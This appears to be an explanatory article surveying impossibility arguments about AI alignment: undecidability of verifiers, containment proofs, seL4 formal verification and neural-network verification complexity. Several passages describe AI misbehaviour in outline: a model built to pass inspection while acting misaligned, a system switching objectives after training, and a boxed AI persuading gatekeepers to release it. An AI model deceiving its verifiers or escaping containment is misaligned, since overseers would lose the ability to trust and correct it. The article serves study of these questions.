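# Can AI alignment be guaranteed, optimised or scaled for ever? Impossibility arguments and the assumptions behind them

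## What does it mean to say that alignment is impossible?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to act as people want. In 1960, before the term was in use, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a task to a machine they cannot interfere with should be very sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Developers now work on the problem mostly through training. People compare a model's answers or write principles, and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer.

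Most alignment research assumes that the problem has a solution, but some researchers and philosophers argue that it has none. They draw on theorems from logic and computer science, on moral disagreement, and on forecasts about machines far more capable than people. They are often arguing for different claims, because both "alignment" and "impossible" have several meanings.

### Aligned with what?

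An AI system is aligned when it acts as some stated target requires. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) sets out six candidates for that target. A system aligned with instructions does what the user tells it to do, even when the wording leaves out something the user wanted. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent trained to maximise its score circled collecting points and never finished the race. A system aligned with expressed intentions does what the user meant, which may still be misinformed or cruel. Revealed preferences are what a person's behaviour shows they prefer, and they include addictions, malice and the low expectations of people who have had little. Informed preferences are what the person would want if rational and well informed, but such a person can still want to hurt someone. Interests are what is objectively good for the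 person, but theft can be in a person's interest. Values, the widest target, cover what the system morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society, which leaves open whose definition counts.

A system can meet one of these targets and fail the next. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) gives the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" A system that takes this literally brakes in the middle of the highway. One with some common sense pulls onto the shoulder. A system that models the passenger guesses that they need a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. A system that acts on its own view of what is good for the passenger stops at the gym without waiting for a command, because it judges that the passenger would benefit.

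Developers rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that relying on preferences is not enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences can serve as measurable stand-ins for values, meaning what people really want, but should not be the target themselves.

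Whichever target people choose, they have to set it before they judge the behaviour. Gerrit Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system was aligned by the intentions and knowledge of that year. If Transformers later led to severe harm, someone judging only by consequences could call the same act misaligned. By that standard, almost any bad outcome counts as misalignment, which makes it too easy to show that alignment is impossible.

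Formal definitions need the same care. Yampolskiy quotes one by Worley, which gives a person H and an AI system A a utility function each, a number for how good each option is. A is aligned with H over a set of options X if, for all x and y in X,

$$U_H(x) \le U_H(y) \text{ implies } U_A(x) \le U_A(y).$$

One definition of alignment requires the system to like y at least as much as x whenever the person does. Taken literally, this admits a system that cares about nothing, since such a system gives every option the same number. It also excludes a system with a harmless preference of its own, because when the person is indifferent between two options, the condition applies in both directions and the system must be indifferent too. A proof that no system meets this definition would have little bearing on other definitions.

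### What an impossibility theorem proves

An impossibility theorem proves that nothing can meet all of a given set of conditions at once. Suppose a host wants thirteen dinner guests, no two of them born in the same month. This is impossible because there are only twelve months. The proof covers every possible guest list, including those nobody has thought of yet, but it no longer applies if the host invites only twelve guests. With theorems about AI, too, much depends on what the conditions are and whether they apply to real systems.

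Many of these theorems concern algorithms, step-by-step procedures that a computer can follow mechanically. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. The best-known example is whether a given program will ever stop running, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in the 1930s. A problem is intractable if an algorithm could solve it in principle but no known algorithm stays practical as the problem grows. For example, trying every combination opens a safe with four dials of ten digits each in at most ten thousand attempts. The same method would work with forty dials, but it would take longer than the sun will last. Faster computers help a little with intractable problems but can't make an undecidable question decidable.

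The question is usually whether there can be a verifier, a procedure that examines an AI system and decides whether to certify it as aligned. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give the verifier the system's code and a judge function that returns true or false for any input-output pair. The verifier has to determine whether the judge function returns true for the system's output on every input.

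A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, and complete if it certifies every aligned one. Either property is easy to get alone, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. It is hard to get both at once for all possible systems. It is much less demanding to ask for a sound verifier that certifies some systems, even if it also rejects some aligned ones.

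### The strongest claim

In its strongest form, the claim that alignment can never be solved has three parts:

1. No guarantee of alignment holds permanently.
2. No system, and no objective given to a system, is optimal by every reasonable moral standard.
3. No method works at every scale of capability and use. This includes any "moral engine", a single procedure that takes any situation and returns the right action.

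A guarantee is a proof, from stated assumptions, that a system meets its target in every case covered. The claims that alignment cannot be guaranteed, optimised or scaled for ever are separate, and one can be false while another is true. For instance, a system might be permanently guaranteed to meet a target that half of humanity rejects. This would refute the claim that alignment cannot be guaranteed, but not the claim that it cannot be optimised.

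Yampolskiy argued for the first part in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, comparing the control of superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his argument as numbered premises. AI systems keep improving and will eventually modify themselves. Permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, which no complex software has ever done. Formal proof can approach certainty but not reach it. A system that modifies itself can store parts of its code outside itself, where guarantees no longer hold. There is no second attempt after an existential disaster.

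Of these premises, only the ones about self-modification and formal proof could become a theorem. The premise about bugs is based on past software, and a guarantee doesn't require bug-free code, since a program can have many bugs without any of them breaking its target. Having no second attempt makes failure more serious but no more certain. The analogy with perpetual motion proves nothing, because perpetual motion fails due to conservation of energy, a law with extensive experimental support, and nobody has found a corresponding law that makes safety decline over time.

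For the second part, *Mission Impossible* argues from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's judgments into one. When groups hold coherent but conflicting moral views about the same action in the same situation, no single policy can satisfy them all, except degenerate ones. When the groups disagree more strongly, combining their views can produce a policy that every group rejects. Walter Barta (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by analogy with the theological question of whether one being could be all-powerful, all-knowing and all-good. Barta argues that the optimal versions of these properties conflict in a physical system, so real systems lie on a Pareto frontier, the set of options where improving one quality means giving up some of another. Neither argument rules out a system that everyone finds acceptable, even if nobody considers it ideal.

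The third part is the least formal. Yampolskiy told the podcast that people can "definitely keep up for a while" with the dangers, but not indefinitely, because the cognitive gap eventually grows too wide and an attacker needs only one opening. The blog essay *AI Alignment is the 21st Century's Version of Perpetual Motion* gives a philosophical version, arguing that good people are reliable because they have lived a human life, and that no set of numbers on a chip can hold what that life gave them. If this is right, a moral engine fails at every scale. But the essay ties alignment to being a moral person, and a system can follow instructions or respect a ban on certain actions without being one.

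### Weaker claims

Several weaker claims often pass for the strong one.

| Claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| No general test exists: no verifier is right about every possible AI system | Systems that engineers design so that a proof is possible |
| No perfect test is fast: a correct test exists for systems of limited size but can take impractically long | Small systems, easy cases, and cautious tests that reject some good systems |
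| No current method suffices | A method that nobody has found yet |
| Alignment is merely hard | Success, given enough time and effort |

In public debate, people tend to treat support for one row as support for another. An article in Scientific American cited a 2022 journal paper by Yampolskiy for its claim that "there is no solution" to the alignment problem. According to the article, Yampolskiy argues that people cannot understand how AI works now or predict what it will do. That supports the third row, but concluding that there is "no solution" also requires an argument that the lack of understanding is permanent.

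Someone can expect AI to end badly without believing that alignment is impossible. In 2017 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky bet that unaligned AI would destroy the world by 2030. Yet in remarks that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky calls the problem solvable, in the sense that its known parts look "of limited complexity and non-magical", and says he would feel very relaxed given 200 years and no penalty for failure. Yampolskiy also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought that solving safety well enough to move forward was "feasible but not easy".

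One can also accept the first part of the strong claim and still hope to solve alignment in a narrower sense. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a solution as building superintelligent agents that do not seek power in unintended ways and whose main benefits people can obtain. His definition does not require safety for all time.

### "For every system" and "there is a system"

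It is possible to build a provably aligned system even though no general method can determine whether an arbitrary system is aligned. The most common mistake is to take the lack of a general test to mean that no aligned system can exist. Melo and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an image classifier that outputs a number for its confidence that a picture shows a cat, where the target is that this number always lies between 0 and 1. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it meets this target. But an engineer can add a last step that replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. Provided the rest of the program always finishes, the classifier then meets the target on every input, and the proof takes one line.

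It is true that for every verifier there is a system it gets wrong, but false that there is a system every verifier gets wrong. For any single system, either the verifier that always approves or the one that always rejects gives the right answer. Neither claim implies that all systems are misaligned. The classifier's target is very modest, and Melo and colleagues concede that in practice the main difficulty is writing a judge function for what people actually care about.

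Yudkowsky argued, in a passage that Yampolskiy reprints, that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so one counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky also distinguished between using "impossible" to mean a mathematical proof from specified axioms and using it to mean "I can't see any way to do that."

### Three versions of the case

Yampolskiy explicitly aims at the first of those uses. The 2020 paper asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. It concludes that the control problem cannot be solved and that people can hope for "Safer AI" but never 100% safe AI. It grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully verifiable and safe.

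One of its main arguments is that if people keep control, they may give foolish or malicious orders, but if the AI system decides, people are no longer in control. This dilemma is a reason to doubt that we can have both control and safety, but alignment is a separate question. The system that drives its passenger to the gym has taken control away from the passenger, but it may still be perfectly aligned with the passenger's interests.

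Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) offers a short proof that no person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. A person who could do so could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Even if the proof holds, it does not rule out a guarantee, which concerns properties that hold whatever the individual decisions are. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, as Yampolskiy notes, but they could predict that it would try to win. They could also have proved that it would make only legal moves.

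Großmann's case is more recent and more guarded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has called for a halt to AI development until the alignment problem "has been solved". Großmann takes this to imply that the work will one day be finished, and disagrees. Großmann makes three claims, each meant to hold even if the one before it fails. The first is that alignment is not well defined, because human values vary, conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI. The second is that even if someone specifies a target, alignment with it is not solvable. The third is that even where alignment appears solvable, it is not sufficient, because aligned systems can still do harm together.

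Großmann uses "not solvable" to mean that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests. "We do not argue that every alignment problem is unsolvable," Großmann writes, adding that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. The supporting theorems are worst-case results, about the hardest instances of a problem, and Großmann accepts that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify. The defence of using them, that a general guarantee must also cover rare and difficult cases, is fair but limited.

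The third version does not rely on theorems. In the 2025 essay *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, Nate Sharpe compares a paper that solves alignment to one titled "How to Achieve Permanent Marital Bliss". Raising children and managing an economy are never solved either. Parents and central banks watch, adjust and renegotiate because the people involved keep changing. Sharpe expects the same of AI, with the added difficulty that the AI systems will be smarter and more numerous than the people adjusting them.

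This is a good argument against a one-off fix, but a weaker one against solutions in general, because a procedure for keeping up with change can itself be a solution. A thermostat follows a setting that its owner alters every day, yet we can say that engineers have solved the heating of rooms without making a category mistake. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can specify how an AI system should follow changing human wishes, and show that it will. This is harder than with a thermostat, because an AI system may influence what people want.

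### Five mechanisms

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected more than forty impossibility results that bear on AI and sorted them by the cause of the impossibility. They think most arise because something small has to cover something larger.

Some impossibility arguments rest on the limits of deduction, where finite proofs and programs have to settle infinitely many questions. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and Rice's theorem extends this result to other questions about what programs do. Other arguments rest on indistinguishability, which means that the available data fit two explanations equally well. An adult who loses at chess to a child may be playing badly or losing on purpose to be kind, and the moves are the same either way. Anyone who tries to infer people's values from their behaviour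 faces this problem all the time.

Induction is the step from limited experience to a general rule. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* questions this step for language models, arguing that however aligned a model looks in tests, there are infinitely many misaligned concepts it may learn later. This is true, but a similar doubt applies to a bridge that has carried every lorry so far, and the number of possibilities does not tell us how probable they are. Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves note that the best-known theorems of this type, which show that no learning method beats any other on average over all conceivable problems, stop applying once the problems have some structure.

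Trade-offs arise when several goods cannot all be maximised at once. The standard example is Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking has all the properties one would want. Intractability arises when a problem can be solved in principle but would take too long in practice, like opening a safe with forty dials by trying every combination. Testing an AI system on every possible input runs into this problem because each extra bit of input doubles the number of cases.

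Brcic and Yampolskiy mark several entries in the collection as unproven, including Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. They list the uncontrollability of AI as proved only "under degenerate conditions". That proof concerns control by literal command, and they point out that it would also show that nobody can control another human being, or themselves. They take this as a sign that the concept of control needs more work. They conclude that deduction rules out guarantees of 100% safety but that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable, and they leave open how high a probability would be enough.

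## Can any procedure tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned?

No algorithm can tell, for every possible AI system, whether it is aligned. The proof starts from the halting problem, which Turing showed to be undecidable.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish or run for ever on a given input. Running the program and waiting doesn't settle it, because a program that is still going after a year may stop tomorrow.

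Suppose someone has written a program H that always gets this right. A programmer can then use H to build another program, D, which takes the code of any program P as its input and works as follows:

1. D uses H to find out whether P stops when its input is P's own code.
2. If H's answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H's answer is "runs for ever", D stops.

When D is run on its own code, it loops for ever if H's answer is that it stops, and stops if H's answer is that it runs for ever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

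A more intelligent checker would not help. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues from known physics that no physical device can compute anything that a Turing machine, Turing's simple model of a computer, cannot. A superintelligence might be much faster than today's computers, but it still could not solve the halting problem.

### An agent that does harm only if a program stops

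A new question is usually proved undecidable by a reduction, which shows that anyone who could answer it could also solve the halting problem. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) gives a reduction for harmful AI. For any program M and input w, it constructs an agent that first runs M on w, in isolation from the outside world, and then does something harmful.

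The agent reaches the harmful step only if M stops on w. Someone could therefore give the agent's code to a perfect harm detector and learn whether M stops, without running the agent. This works for every M and every w, so the detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The argument holds for any definition of harm under which at least one action is harmful and running M in isolation is not.

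Alfonseca and colleagues conclude from this that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They assume that such a machine could run any program, and that its input, the state of the world, could be equally complex. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy must be both sound and complete, so one that blocks every harmful action and a few harmless ones would not count, although most people would call it containment. They do consider the extreme case of sealing the machine in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that keeps signals out, but object that people would then lose its benefits. Many options exist between that extreme and a perfect filter.

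The reduction also works for a single agent if M and w are part of its input rather than its code. No algorithm can then tell, for every input, whether that agent will do harm. This can only happen if the agent does harm on infinitely many inputs, so it can't happen with a harmless one.

### Rice's theorem

The same method works for almost any question about what programs do, as Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) builds a wider impossibility argument on Rice's theorem. Stating the theorem requires two definitions.

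A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on what output a program gives for each input, including whether it runs for ever and gives none. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem is that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it.

To prove it, suppose that a program that never stops on any input lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. For any M and w, build a program T that first runs M on w and then behaves like q:

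$$T(y) = \begin{cases} q(y) & \text{if } M \text{ stops on } w, \\ \text{no output} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

T has the property exactly when M stops on w, so an algorithm that recognised the property would solve the halting problem. If the program that never stops has the property, the proof works the same way with a q that lacks it. This is the case for "never gives a harmful output", because the program that never stops gives no outputs. Here q is a harmful program, and T is essentially the agent that Alfonseca and colleagues describe.

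Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. Gumbau Mezquita's example is whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. Fox uses this limit to reply to Alfonseca and colleagues. A machine might write a secret into its memory, where an observer could read it, then erase it and give an innocent output. Whether the machine is contained then depends on how it computes its outputs, so the theorem does not apply. Fox accepts that containment is undecidable if it concerns only outputs, but otherwise considers the question open.

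Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but the harm proof doesn't depend on it. If the harmful act in that proof is leaking a secret, the agent leaks the secret exactly when M stops, provided that running M leaks nothing. Fox suspects that containment is undecidable anyway, partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI in a text chat, persuaded human gatekeepers to release him in three of five experiments. Those experiments are good evidence that people can be persuaded, but they have little to do with decidability.

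Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST tried a different approach in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the guardrails that block forbidden prompts. But the unprovable truths in the proof are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful.

### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to inner alignment, the question of whether a system pursues an objective that people have specified perfectly. They worry that a large model might follow the objective during training and switch to another one afterwards. They also argue more directly that every verifier is wrong about at least one model. For any verifier, someone can write a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. If the verifier certifies the model, the model gives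 a misaligned output, and if the verifier rejects it, all its outputs are aligned. Nobody would build this model by accident, but a system that was trying to pass inspection might come to resemble it.

Melo and colleagues also describe how to build systems that provably have a given property. They start with a finite set of simple models that provably have the property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Every system that engineers build from these in finitely many steps also has the property. There are infinitely many such systems, and a computer could list them one after another, which is what the paper means by an enumerable set of aligned AIs.

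Their main example is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so any finite stack of layers always halts. Engineers can add a correcting last step, like the cat classifier's, to any model that halts. This step runs the judge function on each output and replaces those it rejects, which makes the model slower and somewhat less useful.

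The approach is sound, but operations that preserve halting are much easier to find than operations that preserve good behaviour. Programs that are safe separately can be harmful when combined, just as two safe cleaning products can give off poisonous gas when mixed. Melo and colleagues do not list parts that could be used to build, for example, an honest assistant.

Melo and colleagues also point out that a guarantee of halting is easy to lose. A language model produces text piece by piece and might never produce the marker that ends it, so developers set a maximum length. But an agent that calls the model repeatedly may still run for ever. They propose that every AI system should have a built-in limit, such as a step counter, that forces it into a final state. They stress that this would make the system's alignment decidable but would not make the system aligned.

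Checking an agent also requires a limit on its inputs, even if the agent always finishes. For example, an agent could receive a number n, run M on w for n steps, and do harm if M has stopped by then. This agent always finishes, but whether it ever does harm still depends on whether M stops. If inputs have a maximum length, as in the neural network example, there are only finitely many to check.

### Finite machines

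Every real computer has a finite memory and therefore a finite number of possible states, so its halting problem is decidable in principle. Melo and colleagues reply that checking one computer in this way takes a much bigger one, which would itself need an even bigger one to check it. This regress is less serious than it sounds, because the checking program can be short and simple even if it needs a lot of memory, and people can prove a short program correct without running through all its states.

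Gumbau Mezquita has a stronger reply, based on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The theorem concerns statements in first-order logic, the standard formal language for claims such as "every x stands in this relation to some y". Such a statement may be true of some finite structures and false of others. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such statement, whether it is true of all finite structures.

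The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a statement that describes a finite grid of time steps and memory cells on which M starts, follows its rules and eventually stops. Such a grid exists exactly when M stops, so the statement's negation is true of all finite structures exactly when M never stops.

Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible hardware configuration and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed structure is safe, though the search may take impractically long, but argues that a guarantee for a general AI must cover every configuration because the AI may modify itself into any of them.

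Certifying every finite configuration is far more than anyone needs for a fixed system. A company that runs a model in a data centre needs a guarantee for that data centre, and a new guarantee if it expands. "All finite configurations" includes computers with more parts than there are atoms in the observable universe. With any upper limit on size, only finitely many configurations remain and the question is decidable again.

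The theorem is also about arbitrary statements. A particular statement can still have a short proof that covers every finite structure, just as a programmer can prove that a sorting program works on lists of every length.

### A kernel with a proof

Engineers have proved substantial programs correct. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave exactly as a formal specification requires. The kernel therefore never crashes, and every call to it finishes, even if a malicious program makes the call.

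This does not conflict with Rice's theorem. People worked out the proof, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked it. Finding a proof can require ingenuity, but checking a finished one is mechanical and always finishes. A verifier can therefore require a proof with each system and certify only the systems whose proofs are correct. It is sound but not complete, because it rejects good systems that arrive without a proof.

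The developers designed seL4 with the proof in mind. They kept interrupts mostly off while the kernel runs, and they moved memory allocation decisions out of the kernel so they only had to prove that the allocation mechanism works. They first wrote a prototype in a restricted part of the Haskell programming language and proved that all its functions terminate. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on general tools, compared with 2.2 person-years for designing and writing the kernel. Work on the proof also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, after early use had found 16.

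*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes keeping the seL4 proof up to date for almost a decade as the code changed, by which time proofs and specifications ran to 480,000 lines. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, though defects did turn up in unverified parts and configurations.

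The guarantee does not show that the specification describes what users want, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge. It also depends on conditions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, including that the hardware works and that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct. If a cosmic ray changes the memory, for example, the proof no longer applies.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of counterexample. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence, they say, would use a Turing-complete language (one that can express any algorithm), have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, since seL4's developers used ordinary C and their proof covers every possible call.

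seL4 also shows that containing a program doesn't always require predicting it. In the configurations with security proofs, an application running on the kernel cannot change data without authorisation or interfere with the resources of other applications. This is true of any application, including one whose behaviour is undecidable, because the kernel only has to check permissions. It is a limited form of containment, which does nothing to stop a person from reading the application's output and acting on it.

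### Programs that nobody designed

A better answer for defenders of impossibility is that nobody writes a modern AI system the way people wrote seL4. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, then an automatic search adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. Nothing in that search favours networks that are easy to reason about.

The seL4 proof relies on more than 150 invariants, which are facts that remain true whatever the kernel does. One is that a reference always points to an object of the expected type. In the first and larger stage of the proof, finding and proving invariants took 80% of the effort, even though the people involved had designed the kernel and could change it when they could not complete a proof. Nobody has a comparable list of invariants for a large language model, or a specification of good behaviour to verify it against.

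AI may reduce the work of writing proofs. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small, seven-billion-parameter model to write proofs for seL4. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems whose proofs they had kept out of its training data. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different selection of theorems. But people had already decided which theorems were worth proving, and the model received each one ready-made, along with relevant definitions and lemmas from the project.

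This answer is a serious objection to treating seL4 as a model for AI, but it no longer depends on undecidability. A trained network of fixed size, with limits on its input and on the length of its output, always halts and has finitely many cases to check. If nobody can certify it, that is because checking takes too much computation or because there is no specification to check it against, and better methods or a different choice of network can change both.

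## Can one particular AI be certified for every input?

A trained neural network of fixed size always finishes its computation, so the obstacle to checking it is the amount of work. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so a classifier for such pictures has $256^{3072}$ possible inputs. Nobody can try them one by one, so a verifier has to deal with many inputs at once.

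### Why checking a network is hard

Engineers build many networks from units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

For any given input, each ReLU is either on or off. Within any one pattern of on and off, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input that produces that pattern breaks a simple requirement, such as an upper limit on the output. But a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to $2^{300}$ patterns, a number with 91 digits.

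In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues gave strong evidence that no method can avoid this growth for every network. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input, within a given range, that breaks a given linear requirement. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, which here means running the network on the offending input and looking at the output. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated quickly into it. A fast method for checking all such networks would therefore also solve quickly thousands of scheduling, packing and routing problems for which people have sought fast methods for decades.

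The proof works because a network can imitate a logical formula. In the problem 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not c" is $1 - c$, and "a or b or c" is

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c),$$

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all the clauses. For each input $x$ it then subtracts $x - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, a penalty that is zero only if $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. If the formula has $k$ clauses, the output can reach $k$ only if some choice makes them all true. Anyone who can tell whether the output ever reaches $k$ can therefore solve 3-SAT.

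### Is P equal to NP?

This is evidence that checking ReLU networks is difficult, but not proof. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time method for checking ReLU networks exists. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has published a proof.

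AI has recently settled several related questions, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$, and OpenAI also refuted it. This makes no practical difference to checking a network. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Translating a question about a network into 3-SAT also makes it larger, which can cancel out the time saved.

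The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the probability that P and NP differ at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a blog post of 24 November 2026. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it when Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Four days after the post, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported rumours of unpublished results in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, but the question remains open.

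Katz's theorem is a worst-case result. If P and NP differ, it implies that every fast method fails on some networks, such as those that imitate difficult formulas, but the particular network an engineer wants to certify may not be one of them.

### What verification tools can do

Verification tools calculate with ranges of inputs instead of trying inputs one at a time. Suppose a network computes $\text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. Then $2x - 1$ lies between −1 and 1, so the output of the ReLU lies between 0 and 1. These two steps prove that the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1. Interval bound propagation calculates ranges in the same way, layer by layer, for larger networks.

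The resulting ranges always include every possible value, but they are often too wide. For $x - x$ the method gives a range from −1 to 1, because it doesn't account for both terms being the same. Better tools track more of these relationships. If the result is still inconclusive, they split the problem, for example into one case where a particular ReLU is on and another where it is off. Given enough time this settles the question, but each round of splitting can double the number of cases.

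*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks that such tools now attempt. One task uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The tools must determine whether small changes to a picture, to one pixel in some cases and to all of them in others, can change its classification. Katz and colleagues had earlier tested their tool on networks with 300 ReLUs from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones.

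Newer designs are harder to check. One task uses vision transformers, which are related to language models, but its proposers cut the networks down to two or three layers, and these classify only about 60% of pictures correctly. The tools get 100 seconds per picture to prove that its classification survives a change of one brightness step out of 255 in every pixel. Large language models can have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG-16.

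Most of these image certificates cover only images very close to one picture, because nobody can write down a formula for all pictures of a cat. A certificate can cover more when the inputs have a plain meaning. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. It requires, among other things, that the estimate stay within an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie within given ranges.

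The network a tool checks can also differ from the one a computer runs, because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their numbers. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules on this point in 2026, but they warn that a case very close to the limit can still give different results depending on how the computer does the calculation.

### Soundness, completeness and speed

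Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means running in time polynomial in the size of the system. Any two of these properties are possible together. A tool that works through every case is sound and complete but can be very slow. Interval bounds are sound and fast but leave some good systems without a certificate. A verifier that approves everything is complete and fast but not sound.

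Part of the argument is the familiar claim that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast. This follows from Katz's theorem for networks of fixed size and from Rice's theorem for designs that can run any program. Agarwal accepts that today's language models, with their limited context and finite precision, count as networks of fixed size, so for them this part of the argument depends on P and NP being different.

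The other part is meant to hold even if P equals NP. A fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system could behave exactly like an aligned one on all of them. The verifier must then give both systems the same verdict. It is unsound if it approves both and incomplete if it rejects both.

Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier so simple that one can check everything by hand. Its input $x$ is a number between 0 and 1, and it has a single parameter θ:

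$$f_\theta(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > \theta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The classifier is aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, that is, if θ is at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, yet they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who tries no inputs in that interval cannot tell them apart.

But the verifier doesn't need to query any inputs. Agarwal defines it as a procedure that receives the system itself, so it can read θ and compare it with 0.05. This one step gives the right answer for every classifier in the family. The proof assumes that a verifier can only query the system, but the definition doesn't include that restriction. The difference matters because calculations on the parameters can cover infinitely many inputs in a few steps, as with the interval bounds that Agarwal also discusses.

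The example fails even if the tester can only choose inputs and see the classifier's outputs. For $x = 0.05$, the classifier with θ = 0.04 outputs 1 and the one with θ = 0.06 outputs 0. If the tester certifies every classifier that outputs 1 for this input, the only mistake is to reject the one whose θ is exactly 0.05. On a real computer, which can represent only finitely many numbers, the tester can avoid even that mistake by instead using the smallest number above 0.05 that the computer can represent.

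Agarwal also derives a minimum for how much a tester must miss. With $n$ queries, a sound tester wrongly rejects all the aligned classifiers in an interval at least

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)}$$

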